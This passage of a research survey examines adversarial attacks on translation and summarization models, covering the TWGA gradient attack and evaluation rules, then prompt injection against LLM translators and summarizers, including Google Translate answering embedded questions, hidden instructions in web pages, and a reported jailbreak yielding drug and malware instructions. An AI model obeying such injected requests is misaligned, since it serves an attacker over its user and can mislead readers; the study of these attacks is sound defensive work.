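The check can also reject real errors. A rule that treats a removal as invalid whenever the original term disappears from the source would reject the change from "100°F" to "102°F" that made Google output 22°C. It would also reject many misspellings, such as "FbeminisMin" for "Feministin", which the model translated as "ruin" even though a German reader could still recognise the word.

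The 67.71% figure for targeted flips therefore needs particular care. Wallace and colleagues designed the attack to replace a word with its antonym, but Wu and colleagues counted an attempt as a success if the original word disappeared. For example, an attack might try to turn "groß" (big) into "klein" (small) in the German translation by replacing "big" with "grey" in the English source. The two tests would score the possible translations as follows.

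| Model writes | Wallace and colleagues' test | Wu and colleagues' test | Is it a mistranslation of "grey"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "grau" (grey) | Failure | Success, but invalid | No |
| "klein" (small) | Success | Success, but invalid | Yes |

The original test excluded the harmless case in the first row, because the antonym had to appear and the search couldn't write "small" in the English. The share of invalid removals therefore can't be used to lower the success rates that Wallace and colleagues reported for their copies of commercial services. It is also unclear whether the search in the audit still aimed at antonyms, because Wu and colleagues write that they kept the original settings but describe the goal as removal.

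Seq2Sick received a fairer test, since the audit used the goal it was built for. Even so, it may be able to do better than 33.0% without using translations of the keyword. The search could use any word, and it had no penalty for choosing "sleeping" when that worked. If those translations had been banned, it might have found another edit for some of the 371 sentences.

### Leaving the target word alone

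Wu and colleagues propose rules that should prevent most invalid successes, instead of filtering them out afterwards. The attacker now picks a word in the English source, such as "working", and may edit everything except that word. The attack succeeds if the model no longer translates the chosen word correctly, so the attacker can't succeed by deleting it from the source.

An attack counts as a success only if all of the word's dictionary translations are missing from the output. Otherwise, an edit could succeed just by changing which meaning of the word is correct. For example, "working" can be translated as 工作 if a person is working, or as 作用 if something is having an effect. If an edit changes the context from the first meaning to the second, the model should change its translation too.

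Finally, the altered source has to be a fluent, meaningful sentence. In a string of unrelated words, "working" may have no clear meaning, and a translator could reasonably leave it out.

These rules require only a dictionary entry for the target word, not a human translation of the whole sentence, so researchers can apply them to large amounts of text. But a success isn't always an error, because the target word can be part of a phrase with its own translation. If an edit turns "on the left hand" into "on the other hand", a good Chinese translation is 另一方面, which doesn't contain the usual word for a hand. Unless the dictionary lists 方面 under "hand", the attack counts as a success. The rules measure one kind of mistranslation more reliably, but they exclude attacks that edit the target word itself, including the change from 100°F to 102°F.

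### How TWGA searches

Wu and colleagues built the Targeted Word Gradient adversarial Attack (TWGA) to attack models under these rules. TWGA gives every vocabulary token a score at each position in the source and adjusts the scores by gradient descent, whereas Seq2Sick moves embeddings.

The scores form a table $P$ with one row per source token and one column for each of about 48,000 English tokens. At the start, each row has a fixed positive score for the original token and zero for everything else. TWGA adds random noise $g$ to the scores and applies a softmax:

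$$\Gamma_{i,j} = \frac{\exp\left((P_{i,j} + g_{i,j})/\tau\right)}{\sum_v \exp\left((P_{i,v} + g_{i,v})/\tau\right)}$$

This is the Gumbel-softmax, named after the distribution of the noise. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the result favours the leading token. As an invented example, suppose the source is "She is working at the office", and the row for "office" has scores of 3 for "office", 1 for "harbour" and 0 for "moon". Without noise and at a temperature of 1, the tokens get weights of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. If the noise is 0.2, 2.5 and −0.4, the weights become about 0.42, 0.57 and 0.01, and "harbour" leads.

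The noise lets TWGA try many different sentences from the same table. Because the weights change smoothly with the scores, which they would not if TWGA picked a single token, the attacker can calculate gradients and use them to improve the table.

The loss has two parts. The first pushes the target word's translations out of the output. If $H$ is the set of tokens that make up its dictionary translations and $z$ are the decoder's logits, the loss at each output position is

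$$\sum_{h \in H} \max\left(0,\; z^{(h)} - \max_{y \notin H} z^{(y)} + \mu\right)$$

If 工作 is a single token with a logit of 5, the highest logit outside $H$ is 4.2 and the margin $\mu$ is 1, then 工作 contributes 1.8 to the loss. It contributes nothing once its logit is at least 1 below the highest logit outside $H$. TWGA sums these contributions over all positions and divides by the number of dictionary translations. This loss resembles Seq2Sick's non-overlapping loss, but it lowers the logits of the same few tokens at every position instead of the logit of a different original token at each one.

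The second part is for fluency. TWGA draws a sentence from the weights and measures how improbable it is under two language models with GPT-2's architecture, one predicting each token from the tokens before it and the other from the tokens after it. The loss doesn't require the new sentence to mean the same as the old one, so apart from the target word, it can say something quite different as long as it is fluent.

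After adjusting the table, TWGA adds fresh noise and picks the token with the highest weight at each position, leaving the target word unchanged. A replacement must match the original token in capitalisation and in whether it is an unfinished piece of a word. If the resulting sentence doesn't make the model mistranslate the target word, TWGA tries again with new noise, stopping after 100 attempts.

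### Success under the stricter rules

Wu and colleagues trained an LSTM and a transformer on 31 million English-Chinese sentence pairs and tested TWGA on both. From each WMT20 sentence, they took up to three nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs as separate targets and kept those that the model translated correctly before the attack. This produced 2,311 test cases for the LSTM and 2,263 for the transformer. A larger set of web text from ParaCrawl provided another 53,834 for the transformer.

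| Attack | Success, LSTM | Success, transformer | Success, transformer on web text | Source changed, transformer on news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random replacement | 14.85% | 10.60% | 8.24% | 32.05% |
| TextFooler | 45.05% | 32.79% | not tested | 7.82% |
| Targeted flips | 33.85% | 34.47% | not tested | 6.85% |
| Seq2Sick, reversed | 57.68% | 47.19% | 42.44% | 14.62% |
| TWGA | 82.82% | 72.91% | 57.87% | 12.15% |

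The random baseline fell from 53.89% in the audit to 10.60% on the same transformer, mainly because random edits could no longer hit the target word. The new figure is also well below the 19.4% left after the dictionary check. The choice of target words may explain part of the difference. The stricter rules probably also contribute, since they no longer count a switch to another correct translation as a success.

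On the transformer, TWGA succeeded nearly seven times as often as random replacement and changed less than half as much of the source. This is the study's best evidence that a search can make a model mistranslate a word without editing that word. The attacks don't depend on deleting "working" or adding "sleeping", so the invalid successes found in the audit can't explain this result.

Targeted flips also did better than in the audit, succeeding in 34.47% of cases when it couldn't edit the target word, whereas only 14.7% of sentences in the audit had a valid removal. The two tests used different target words, so the rates aren't strictly comparable. Still, the rise suggests that the search often edited the target word because this was easy, and could succeed with other edits when that was forbidden. TextFooler shows no such rise, with 33.1% in the audit and 32.79% in this test.

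TWGA's lead over the other attacks is harder to interpret. TWGA could draw up to 100 sentences for each target, and Wu and colleagues don't say whether the other attacks could also start again after a failure. They also had to adapt the other attacks to a new goal. Seq2Sick is normally used to insert a keyword, so they reversed its loss to make it remove one. Its 47.19% is therefore not a corrected version of the 59.17% from the audit.

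Wu and colleagues left Sadrizadeh and colleagues' 2023 attack out of the table because they considered Seq2Sick's type of loss more suitable for the new goal. They hadn't included the attack in the audit either.

All but one of the attacks succeeded less often on the transformer than on the LSTM. This agrees with Cheng and colleagues' single transformer result, and the comparison is fairer than theirs because both models here use the same training data and both use pieces of words as tokens. But the transformer was a much better translator. Its BLEU score was 38.66, compared with 27.49 for the LSTM. A weaker model may lose a word more easily whatever its architecture, and random edits also worked more often on the LSTM.

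TWGA's success rate dropped by 15 points to 57.87% on web text. The web sentences average about 23 tokens instead of 36, which leaves fewer places to edit. They are also a different type of text, and Wu and colleagues don't separate the effect of text type from that of length. Chance hardly affects the web result because it comes from almost 54,000 test cases, so it is the more precise estimate for ordinary web sentences.

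### Were the altered sentences meaningful?

The stricter rules require a meaningful source, but the success rates don't account for this. Wu and colleagues checked it separately by having people rate 100 sentences for which every attack had succeeded against the transformer.

| Attack | Meaningless | Mediocre | Meaningful |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 13% | 57% | 30% |
| Targeted flips | 8% | 66% | 26% |
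| Seq2Sick, reversed | 16% | 63% | 21% |
| TWGA | 6% | 60% | 34% |

Wu and colleagues emphasise that 94% of TWGA's sentences were not meaningless. This is a generous reading, because the rule requires fluent and meaningful sentences and 60% were only mediocre. If the same shares applied to all of TWGA's successes on news, about 25% of the test cases would have a successful attack with a meaningful source, or about 69% if mediocre sentences also count. The two language models helped less than one might expect. TWGA's lead over TextFooler is only 4 points, which could easily be chance with 100 sentences, although its 13-point lead over Seq2Sick is more convincing.

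Choosing sentences that all four attacks broke probably makes every attack look better, because those sentences are easier to break and likely to need fewer edits. The harder sentences that only TWGA broke may read worse once edited.

The raters judged the English sources but not the Chinese translations, so nobody checked how many of TWGA's successes were mistranslations. The dictionary is the only evidence that the model got the target word wrong, and a good translation that it doesn't list would be counted as wrong. A bilingual reader could check a few hundred sentences, as well as the 468 Seq2Sick insertions that passed the audit.

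TWGA's results also don't transfer to keyword attacks. An attacker who freezes "working" can make its translation disappear, but can't choose what the model writes instead. A comparable test of insertion would bar the search from using translations of the keyword and closely related words, and have people check whether the keyword was an error. Wallace and colleagues' ban on synonyms meets the first requirement, but only for antonyms.

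### Checking without a dictionary

Researchers had already tried other ways to solve the problem. *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation* (Zhang et al., 2021) argued that translating in one direction may not be enough to judge an attack, and proposed round-trip translation. This method translates the attacker's altered sentence into the other language and back, then compares the result with the altered sentence instead of the original.

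In the "sleeping" example, a correct translation would translate back into a sentence about sleeping, which would match the altered source, so the attack would fail the test. If the model had written 睡觉 when the English had no word for sleep, the back-translation probably wouldn't match. The test doesn't require a list of synonyms for every word, and it allows edits to the target word.

However, translating back can introduce errors that make a good translation look bad. It can also hide an error by correcting it to something more plausible. Lai, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Authentic Adversarial Examples beyond Meaning-preserving with Doubly Round-trip Translation*, agree that the original reference translation is unsuitable once the source has changed completely. They propose a criterion based on two round trips, meant to ensure that the error comes from the model under attack.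 Both methods measure the similarity of whole sentences, so a study of keyword attacks would still need to check whether the keyword itself was wrong.

Cheng and colleagues responded only briefly to the earlier criticism. The 2020 version of their paper mentions Michel and colleagues' work as a follow-up that uses several similarity measures, and says their own work focuses on BLEU and the losses they designed. Neither BLEU nor these losses show whether the keyword correctly translates a new word in the source. Others took up the idea more fully. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021), a thesis that includes the 2019 study, lists work that adapted the study's evaluation to other tasks or used its measures to train a system that generates attacks.

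The assumption that Wu and colleagues criticised has persisted since their audit. In their November 2024 paper on hiding sentences, Sadrizadeh and colleagues describe targeted attacks, including Seq2Sick and targeted flips, as inserting or removing keywords while preserving the meaning of the source.

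## Translators and summarizers built on language models

A large language model can translate or summarize without special training, because its user can describe the task in ordinary words. Attackers can therefore try to choose its output by putting a request into the source text, which is simpler than searching for words with the right associations. The model may carry out the request instead of translating or summarizing it. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection, or indirect prompt injection if the request arrives in a web page, email or other document from a third party.

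Language models now compete with the best translation systems. In the English-to-Marathi part of the *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 2.7 and GPT-4.1 scored 4.6, while the conventional multilingual model NLLB scored 12.0 (lower is better).

### A request instead of a search

A conventional translation model receives only the source text. In its training data every source sentence comes with its translation, so a command in the source is one more sentence to translate. A language model receives the task and the source together, as one run of tokens. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) calls the user's request and the operator's instructions $t$, and the untrusted content $u$. The probability of an output $Y$ is then

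$$P(Y \mid t, u) = \prod_i P(y_i \mid t, u, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

Instructions in $u$ have the lowest priority and shouldn't override $t$. But the model computes each output token from both, and it has to learn which sentences are instructions to follow and which are only text to translate or summarize.

Suppose a German letter reports that the police are helping a man, but ends with an instruction for translation software to write only that the police arrested him. A correct translation renders the whole letter in English, including that instruction. The attack succeeds if the model follows the instruction instead of translating it. The attacker needs no gradients and leaves the original words in place.

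The usual test for a keyword attack, checking whether the output contains the keyword, would fail here because a faithful translation of the last line contains "arrested" and would be counted as a successful attack. Researchers studying prompt injection have to check whether the model carried out the request or translated it.

### Translators that answer questions

Sun and Miceli-Barone (2024) made the first measurements in *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models*, using 817 English trivia questions from the TruthfulQA dataset and German, French, Romanian and Russian versions they made of them. They added a request before each question to answer it instead of translating it. They tested six families of models, including T5, GPT-3 and Llama 2, with between 61 million and 175 billion parameters.

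BLEU was a poor measure of whether a model had translated a question or answered it. In one example, an answer that reused most of the question's words scored 39 against the reference translation, while a good translation scored 23. Sun and Miceli-Barone instead counted outputs that ended in a question mark, assuming that the rest were answers or irrelevant text. The table gives the averages for two languages.

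| Direction | Ends in a question mark, no request | With the request |
|---|---|---|
| German to English | 90.4% | 62.9% |
| English to German | 73.1% | 48.6% |
| French to English | 92.6% | 73.4% |
| English to French | 73.9% | 54.5% |

The request lowered the share by 19 to 28 points in each direction. Sun and Miceli-Barone conclude that models are more likely to answer a question in English, the language they handle best. The averages only partly support this. The share was lower for English questions even without the request, but adding the request lowered it about as much for German or French questions as for English ones. The averages for the two directions also cover different models, because the T5 models were tested only from English.

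Larger models were sometimes easier to divert, but size alone doesn't make a model vulnerable. When translating from English to German and French, the older OpenAI models did best at a middle size and much worse at the largest. Two newer OpenAI models of the largest size reversed this trend. Llama 2 also got worse with size when the prompt had no sample translation, but one sample was enough to prevent this.

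Checking for a question mark is a crude test. Llama 2 often passed by repeating the English question instead of translating it, and some T5 models failed because they output only blank spaces.

Miceli-Barone and Sun (2024), in *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation*, then tested the systems in that year's WMT translation contest. They used the direct request and four other formats, which imitate a completed translation followed by a new task. A small version of GPT-4 judged whether each output was a translation, an answer or something else. The results below are for the direct request, averaged over all language pairs.

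| Type of system | Judged a translation | Judged an answer |
|---|---|---|
| General language models | 48% | 46% |
| Language models fine-tuned for translation | 65% | 26% |
| Commercial online services | 76% | 14% |
| Other contest entries | 40% | 22% |

The judge also labelled 6 to 7% of outputs as answers when the source contained no request, so small differences mean little. It was much less reliable for some other formats. In one, it labelled 74% of an online service's Russian outputs as answers, although they scored 84.9 BLEU against the reference translations. That format includes a sample question and its answer, so a faithful translation also contains an answer, which may explain the errors.

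Vulnerability varied widely between models. For the direct request from English to Russian, the judge found answers in every output from Claude 3, 78.5% of those from GPT-4 and 11.4% of those from Aya 23. From English to German, the shares were 97.4% for Claude 3 and 20.1% for GPT-4. Claude 3 also had the highest BLEU score of all the systems on unaltered questions into Russian, so a model can translate well and still be vulnerable. Miceli-Barone and Sun found that better translators were generally more resistant, but translation quality accounted for only 14% of the variation in attack success.

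They also varied the language of the request in translations from Czech to Ukrainian and from Japanese to Chinese. General models answered 23 points less often when the direct request and question were in English than when they were in Czech or Japanese. This is another reason to doubt that English is always the attacker's best choice.

In both studies, the attacker chose the question but not the model's answer. The results measure how often a model abandons its task, but not how often it would write a particular sentence on request. An attacker has to get the model to abandon its task before dictating what it writes.

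### Google Translate starts to chat

Google's move to Gemini brought the problem to one of the most widely used translators. *Prompt injection in Google Translate reveals base model*, a LessWrong post, describes tests on 7 February 2026 that repeated a Tumblr user's discovery. When the input contained a question and a request to answer it, the service sometimes answered the question instead of translating the request. This worked about half the time on one question. Some of the questions had only one right answer, such as a simple sum or the capital of France, so whoever typed them knew in advance what the answer would be.

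Several readers of the post couldn't reproduce the effect. Another reader could in a desktop browser, but not when the browser identified itself as a phone, and one had to switch on automatic language detection first. Google was probably serving different models to different people. Android Central's *Google Translate’s latest upgrade surprised everyone by turning into a chatbot* reports that the newer "Advanced" mode was vulnerable but the older "Classic" mode was not.

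The requests could also produce harmful text. According to The Decoder's *The new Gemini-based Google Translate can be hacked with simple words*, a user who specialises in breaking language models' restrictions got Google Translate to write instructions for making drugs and malware.

These informal tests show that a deployed product had the weakness, but not how common it was. The people who typed the requests also read the results, so nobody was deceived. To mislead someone else, an attacker would have to get the request into a text that person wants translated.

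### Requests hidden in web pages

Summarizers are more exposed to this because people use them on web pages written by strangers. These pages can also contain text that visitors never see, such as page descriptions for search engines, code comments or transparent lettering.

Verma and Yadav (2025), in *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs*, built simple web pages with and without a hidden request and had two models summarize them from the page code and the visible text. They read the summaries themselves and judged that the request had influenced Llama 4 Scout on 41 of 140 pages (29%) and Gemma 9B on 22 (16%). The request succeeded in only four of the eight hiding places they tried.

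A change of style alone counted as a successful attack. In the published example, a hidden instruction made the model summarize a page of customer reviews in the voice of a pirate. The summary was still accurate, so it would not have helped an attacker who wanted to misinform readers. However, a model that follows hidden instructions about style may also follow them about content.

Verma and Yadav also measured how similar the summaries of clean and altered pages were. The average similarity in meaning was about 0.70 for both models, even though one followed almost twice as many requests as the other. Two summaries of the same page differ somewhat even without an attack, and the study doesn't report by how much, so these scores are weak evidence of the attack's effect.

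Real websites contain such requests too. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya et al., 2026) reports about 15,400 confirmed cases on 11,700 pages, found by searching 1.2 billion web addresses and two other databases. About 87% were invisible to human visitors. Site owners' motives included protecting their content from AI companies and detecting bots. Roughly 1,500 of the requests were attempts to manipulate someone's reputation, the aim closest to that of an attacker who wants chosen claims in a summary.

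To test whether the requests worked, the researchers had 13 models summarize 100 pages, each containing a different request. Each model received every page in four forms, for a total of 5,200 runs, and a person checked each result.

| What the model received | Followed the request | Produced an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Structured snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
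| Page code (HTML) | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Full server response, with its headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Khodayari and colleagues think that plain text is riskier because it removes the signs that a sentence was hidden, so the request looks like part of the article. They warn that the low rates for the last two forms may partly reflect models that failed because the input was too long. This can explain only a little of the gap, because excluding the runs with errors raises the rates only to about 1.4% and 0.3%.

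Small models followed 8.0% of the requests in plain text, compared with 2.4 to 3.4% for the other groups. The closed commercial models followed the request in only five of their 800 runs across all four forms, and pointed it out in a quarter of the 800. In six runs, a model warned about the request but still followed it, for example by switching to German.

A determined attacker could probably do better than 3.9%. The researchers found the requests by searching for almost 4,000 known phrases, so their collection favours blatant wording that models may have learned to resist. Many of the requests were also for the model to drop its task and write something like a list of random numbers. A request to add one claim to an otherwise normal summary might work more often. About half of the confirmed cases were in server headers, which a plain-text version of a page leaves out, so some of the plain-text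 runs may not have contained the request.

Training a model for a single task makes injection attacks less likely to succeed. *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) used automatically generated injections to attack models fine-tuned only for summarization, and found up to 90% fewer successful attacks than on GPT-3.5. The models still sometimes followed commands, and words associated with programming could make them write code instead of a summary. Even models that weren't trained to follow instructions did this, probably because their training data included many tutorials and manuals. Similarly, in the contest, models fine-tuned for translation answered about half as many questions as general models.

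### Choosing the next token

A language model can also respond to the older kind of attack, in which a program searches for an input that raises the score of a chosen word. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, measured how much control this gives over a single token. They took passages from Wikipedia and searched for a short prompt to put in front, which would make a chosen token the most likely continuation. With $x_0$ for the passage, $u$ for the prompt and $y$ for the chosen token, the goal is

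$$\arg\max_v P(v \mid u + x_0) = y, \qquad |u| \leq 10$$

where $|u|$ is the length of the prompt in tokens. The search tried prompts of one to three tokens first and then used gradients to look for longer ones. It had to leave the passage unchanged, but the prompt didn't have to make sense.

| Chosen token | Share of cases in which the search succeeded |
|---|---|
| The one that really came next in the passage | Over 97%, in all three models |
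| One of the 75 most likely | At least 85%, in all three models |
| Drawn evenly from the whole ranking | 46.43%, in Falcon-7b |

The first row is the easiest test, because a good language model already gives the real next token a high score. The last row is more surprising, because prompts of four tokens or fewer were enough to produce some of the least likely tokens. Falcon's vocabulary has about 65,000 tokens, so a typical target in this test ranked in the tens of thousands. Among the targets that the search reached, less likely ones didn't need longer prompts. In the 2018 character attacks, targeting even the 100th most likely word rarely worked, but those attacks faced stricter limits on both the edits and the output.

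All these rates are lower limits, since a better search might find prompts for some of the remaining tokens. Bhargava and colleagues also prove that prompts can't produce every output from a single self-attention layer, the part of a transformer in which tokens exchange information. If the fixed text moves the layer's output too far from the target, no prompt of $k$ tokens can correct it, and this limit grows in proportion to $k$. The proof doesn't extend to a whole model, so an attacker can't use it to determine which words are impossible to produce.

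A token is much shorter than a sentence and may be only part of a word. After the forced token, the model continues by itself, so forcing a whole sentence requires a single prompt that leads the model to produce every token in it. If each of 20 tokens independently had an 85% chance of being correct, all 20 would be correct roughly 4% of the time. With a 46.43% chance for each token, this would happen about once in 4.6 million attempts. Ordinary sentences are easier to force than this suggests, because their words aren't independent. Bhargava and colleagues left outputs of several tokens to later work.

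### What the attacker needs and gets

The table compares the main approaches. The last column gives what the attacker tried to control, which not every attempt achieved.

| Attack | Access needed | How the altered source reads | Output the attacker chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character edits (2018) | Model's parameters | Misspelled words | One word in a given position |
| Seq2Sick | Model's parameters | Often ungrammatical | One to three words, anywhere |
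| Flips on commercial services (2020) | Enough translations to train a copy | From normal to odd | One word, anywhere |
| Optimised prompt (2023) | Model's parameters | No need to make sense | One token, directly after the text |
| Injected request | A place in the source text | Normal sentences | Anything from a style to the whole output |

Injecting a request into the input requires the least access and no technical skill. The attacker is also no longer limited to a few keywords, since asking for a sentence is as easy as asking for a word. The earlier attacks had to overcome the decoder's preference for likely text, but if the model follows the request, the attacker's chosen sentence can become the likely text.

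A search often leaves phrases such as "north detectives is apprehended", which look wrong but don't reveal what the attacker wants. An injected request can be grammatical, but anyone who reads it understands its purpose, so the attacker has to hide it or rely on people not reading the source. That is easier on a web page than in a sentence that someone types into a translator.

The success rates in this section can't be used to rank the attacks, because they were measured under different conditions. Seq2Sick's 99.8% counts any output that contains the keyword as a success. The 3.9% for web pages is the success rate of requests that site owners wrote without testing them on these models, and those requests had to work on 13 models without any changes. The edits that Wallace and colleagues tailored to copies of Google, Bing and Systran usually failed on the services themselves.
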